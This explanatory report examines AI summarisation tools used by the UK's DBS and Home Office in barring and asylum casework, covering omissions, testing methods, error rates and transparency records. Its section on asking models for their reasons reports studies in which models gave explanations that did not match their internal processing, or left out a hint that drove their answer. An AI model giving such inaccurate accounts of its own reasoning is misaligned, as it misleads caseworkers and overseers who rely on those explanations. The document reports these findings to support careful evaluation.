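DBS keeps lists of almost 110,000 people who are barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Many cases start when an employer refers someone. Staff first check whether the case falls within the service's legal powers. According to DBS's guide to the process, they look for evidence that the person has engaged in harmful conduct or poses a risk, and that the person works, has worked or might work with these groups. If they find it, the case moves on to a fuller assessment.

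In October 2026, DBS published a transparency record for a tool used at triage, the first look at a case. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. When a caseworker first opens a referral from the online portal, the tool attaches a summary of the evidence, with a citation for each point.

The tool combines three models. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B writes captions for images. Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, so that software can find the passages closest to a query. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B then writes the summary from those passages.

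Automated checks test whether a summary follows from the passages that the search retrieved. As Illingworth points out, they don't test whether those were the right passages. If the search misses a vital sentence on page 143, a summary that omits it can still pass.

About 16 caseworkers handle about 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per working day. They must still review the source material and make every decision. DBS lists over-reliance as a risk and proposes training, guidance, mandatory review of the sources, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. The objection is mostly fair, although quality assurance could catch omissions if the checkers read the original files.

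DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on roughly 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if none of the 140 real summaries had a serious omission, the true rate of serious omissions could plausibly be as high as 2.1% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). At 1,200 cases a month, that would mean about 25 seriously incomplete summaries.

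### The Home Office's asylum trials

Asylum decision-makers read interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages, and they search official notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office has one tool that summarizes the transcripts and a chat-based assistant that finds and summarizes the country notes. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of both tools, which ran between May and December 2024.

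| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Decision-makers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Specialists checked every case summary before a decision-maker saw it. They found that 9% were inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. Reviewers later examined a sample of decisions and found that their quality was similar with and without the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the result applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved.

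Six of 26 survey respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 42% thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. For policy search, 79% were confident that the answers matched the country notes.

The 23-minute saving cut the time to review a transcript by 32%, from about 72 minutes to 49. It isn't clear how decision-makers saved so much time if they still read every page. They may read faster when they already know the outline of a claim, or they may skim. The evaluation relied on times that participants logged themselves and can't distinguish between these explanations.

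None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced a decision. But people are not always good judges of what influences them. One of Allegheny's call screeners denied that the score had ever changed their recommendation, shortly before researchers watched it do so. Government Transformation's *Second AI tool for asylum caseworkers to be rolled out this month* quotes the asylum minister, Alex Norris, as saying that AI gives decision-makers information that "further informs outcomes", which suggests that the summaries are expected to influence some decisions.

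*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a campaigners' briefing that calls for the suspension of both policy search and case summaries, reports that policy search went into full use in July 2025 and case summaries in April 2026. Norris (2026) stated in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires decision-makers to check the summary against the transcript. Both accounts could be right, since someone can read a whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line.

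The minister's answer describes quality checks and plans for evaluation and feedback, but does not mention a specialist approving each summary before decision-makers receive it. If the pilot's error rate still applied, a decision-maker with 100 cases would receive about nine faulty summaries, none of them flagged. The tool may have improved since 2024, but showing that would require a new test.

### Two accurate summaries of one file

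A summary can mislead without containing an error. Suppose that a nursery refers a worker to DBS, and the file establishes eight facts (all invented):

1. A colleague saw her seize a four-year-old boy by the arm, leaving a red mark.
2. The boy was running towards an open gate beside a car park.
3. A second colleague confirms that the gate was open.
4. The nursery gave her a written warning in 2023 for shouting at a child.
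5. A parent complained in 2024 that her daughter was afraid of the worker.
6. The worker had been there for 11 years and had good appraisals.
7. The colleague who reported her had an unresolved grievance against her.
8. The nursery investigated the incident and dismissed her.

Here are two possible summaries.

| Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|
| The nursery warned the worker in 2023 for shouting at a child. In 2024 a parent complained that her daughter was afraid of the worker. A colleague has since seen her seize a four-year-old by the arm, leaving a red mark. The nursery investigated and dismissed her. | A four-year-old was running towards an open gate beside a car park when the worker seized his arm, leaving a red mark. A second colleague confirms that the gate was open. The worker had 11 years' service and good appraisals. The colleague who reported her had an unresolved grievance against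 her. The nursery dismissed her. |

Every sentence in both summaries is true and could have a working link to the file. Summary A describes a pattern of rough treatment, while Summary B describes a rescue followed by an unfair dismissal. A caseworker who read only A would probably send the case on, and one who read only B might close it.

A and B differ mainly in which facts they include. A leaves out the gate, and B leaves out the warning and the complaint. The order of the facts also matters, because readers interpret the incident in light of what they already know. A summary with all eight facts would read differently if it opened with the warning instead of the gate.

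The prompt, the written instruction given to the model, also affects the selection. "List all evidence of harm" would tend to produce something like A, and "describe the incident and its context" something like B. Both instructions are reasonable. An asylum decision-maker who knew that the prompt asked for inconsistencies in the applicant's story would not take a long list of them as a sign that the claim was unusually weak. The agency knows its prompt even when it knows nothing about the training data, so it could easily tell its staff what the prompt says. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office has refused to publicly disclose the prompt for its case summaries.

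In a legal opinion published by the campaign group Open Rights Group, lawyers stressed that both asylum tools create new text instead of just indexing the sources, according to EIN, a British immigration-law information service. An index also selects and orders, but it leads the reader to the witness's own words. DBS seems to recognise the difference in *How to make a good quality barring referral*, which asks employers for first-hand witness statements, "not summary".

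A conscientious caseworker will probably read the file and find the gate. But one who starts with Summary A may read the second colleague's statement as an excuse, and one with three more cases to finish that day may not reach the statement at all. The volunteers who priced New York flats corrected a model's mistakes better when they had made their own estimate first. DBS could similarly show the summary only after the caseworker had read the file, though the summary would then save less time.

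### Training text that agencies haven't seen

Unlike a chemicals regulator, a caseworker using a language model has no list of training examples to compare a new case with. Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues score AI companies on openness in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

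DBS chose GPT OSS 120B, a model whose weights anyone can download. But OpenAI describes its training data only in general terms, as trillions of words and word fragments with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. A caseworker can't tell from that description whether a particular file resembles the data the model was trained on.

Full disclosure would help less here than it does in chemistry. General-purpose models learn from all kinds of material, and a safeguarding file may resemble news reports, court judgments and novels in different ways. Nobody has shown which of these similarities makes a summary of the file more reliable. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summaries of interviews with people whose first language isn't English carry an added risk of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. This is plausible, but the size of the risk needs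 testing, and the Home Office's evaluation reports no error rates by language.

An agency can still compare a new case with the cases on which it tested the tool. DBS capped its 15 redacted cases at 60 pages. A caseworker who opens a 300-page referral full of scanned handwriting should know whether any of the 140 real test cases resembled it, and how good that case's summary was.

### Asking a model for its reasons

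If a chat-based tool leaves something out, the caseworker can ask why. The model will produce a fluent explanation, but it generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it may not match what produced the original output. The explanation method LIME at least tests a model by changing its inputs and measuring how its output changes.

Researchers at Anthropic observed such a mismatch directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59, and found that one internal pathway estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

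Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Still, a caseworker can't tell an honest explanation from an incomplete one by reading it.

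An agency can investigate by experiment instead. In the nursery case, it could delete the colleague's grievance from a copy of the file and rerun the tool several times. If the summaries stop mentioning the gate, the grievance probably affected what the model included. This is too slow for daily casework, but specialists could do it with test files.

### Testing the tool on the agency's own files

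The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that organisations that deploy AI are often badly placed to spot its risks, and that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent harm. This is a good argument for making developers disclose more. But OpenAI doesn't have DBS's case files, so only DBS can find out how well the tool summarises them.

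A useful way to test the summaries is to have experienced caseworkers read the files of closed cases without them, list the facts that could change each decision, and then check which of those facts the summaries left out. Summary B includes six of the eight facts and Summary A only four, but B omits both earlier signs of trouble, so counting the facts isn't enough to compare them.

The agency would also need to check about 600 summaries and find no serious omissions to rule out a serious omission rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence. At DBS's volume, 0.5% would still be six cases a month. Separate results for long files, scanned documents and interviews conducted through an interpreter would be more useful to a caseworker than one overall figure.

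Source links help catch invented statements. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes a tool that flags letters from people who may be at risk and gives a reference to the scanned original, so an employee can quickly check the flag against the letter. The Home Office left references out of its pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, and some users said this limited the time they saved.

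A link can also point to a source that doesn't support the statement. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. Alsherif and Deen identify GPT-4o as the model behind both asylum tools. Citing a transcript already in the prompt should be easier than citing the web, so the 30% figure can't be applied to these tools, but it is a reason to test their links.

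Links do little to reveal omissions, because omitted material has no sentence in the summary to link from. Software could partly help by listing the pages that the summary never cites. In the nursery case, Summary A would then come with a note that it cited nothing from the second colleague's statement.

Second readers can catch omissions if they read the file before the summary. Recidiviz, an American company that develops software for corrections agencies, describes its use of trained reviewers in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*. The reviewers look for missing context and for text that is accurate but misleading in practice. They can't read everything, so the company also uses a second AI system trained on their reviews. This system can cover far more cases but may miss problems that their reviews didn't cover.

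The number of cases a second reader checks also matters. Suppose that 2% of DBS's summaries have a serious omission and second readers check 60 of the 1,200 each month. In a given month, they have a 30% chance of finding no serious omissions, and a manager could easily conclude that there are none. Over a year, they would check 720 summaries and find about 14 with serious omissions.

Finally, an agency should repeat its tests when the model or the prompt changes. It can keep a fixed set of files, run the old and new versions several times on each, and compare the omissions. DBS has an advantage because GPT OSS is downloadable, so nobody can withdraw the version it tested, although Amazon hosts the model for it. The Home Office's evaluation refers only to "a Large Language Model", so an outsider can't tell whether the version now in use is the one the specialists checked in 2024.

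### Language models that rank people in need

Choosing what to put first in a summary means judging what matters most. Researchers have tested similar judgements by asking language models which of two people has the greater need.

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires from households that had sought homelessness services in St. Louis. Two models compared thousands of pairs of households, and software combined their choices into a ranking. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that they were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

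| Group | Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The rankings also barely correlated with the city's official vulnerability scores (−0.20 to 0.22). This doesn't prove the models were wrong, since critics consider the main official score biased and too simple. But a family's place in the queue shouldn't depend on which run an office uses.

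The researchers had to keep the data on their own computers, so they used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which were small even then. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, larger models such as GPT-4 usually gave the same answer when a pair was repeated. The instability may therefore be much lower in the models that agencies now buy, and an agency can measure it.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend two measurements. The first counts contradictions within one run. Suppose that a model compares five households and puts A above everyone and B above everyone but A. It then prefers C to D, D to E, and E to C, which is a circle that no ranking can satisfy. The coefficient of consistency is

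ζ = 1 − (number of circles) / (largest possible number of circles)

Five households can produce at most five circles, so one circle gives ζ = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Tossing a coin for each pair would give an average ζ of 0.5 with five households and close to 0 with hundreds.

The second measurement, Kendall's τ, compares the household rankings from two runs. Five households form ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on the order of eight pairs and disagree on two, τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

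An agency needs both figures, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In tests on homelessness services and emergency-room triage, a Llama model had the fewest contradictions, while a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings from run to run. A consistent prejudice would not show up in either figure, because a model that always put young men last could still score a perfect 1 on both.

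A Canadian study tested a task closer to summarizing. A child-welfare agency was concerned that it stayed involved with some families for too long. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model pick out case notes relevant to the goals in a family's plan, such as a father learning to control his anger, and compared its choices with their own labels. They found that such tools could help signal progress or a departure from the plan. But the tools failed to detect cases that called for a social worker's discretion, where staff would most have wanted help. This suggests that an agency should test summaries of difficult cases separately, since a good average score may come mostly from routine ones.

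### What the transparency record tells a caseworker

DBS published details of the tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the form British public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. Central government departments and some other bodies must complete the form for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. DWP's heavily redacted record for Universal Credit advances uses the same form.

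The first tier is a short introduction. In the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, for instance, it consists of the tool's name, a web address, a contact, and a paragraph explaining that a language model drafts fraud risk assessments from users' documents and expert guides. The second tier covers topics including the models, data, human review, staff training and risks. A DBS caseworker could learn a fair amount from this information, but would still lack what they need to judge a particular summary.

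| Subject | What DBS reports | What a caseworker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The names of all three | Which facts the prompt tells the model to look for |
| Human review | Staff review the evidence and make all decisions | Whether to read the file or the summary first |
| Testing | Made-up data, 15 redacted cases and about 140 real ones | How many summaries had serious omissions, and in what kinds of file |
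| Risks | Inaccuracies, omissions and over-reliance, among others | How often each has occurred |

DBS published its record without an accuracy figure, so the standard evidently doesn't guarantee one. The standard also depends on agencies filing their records promptly. Neither asylum tool was in the public register in June 2026, when Alsherif and Deen wrote their briefing, although policy search had been in full use for almost a year.
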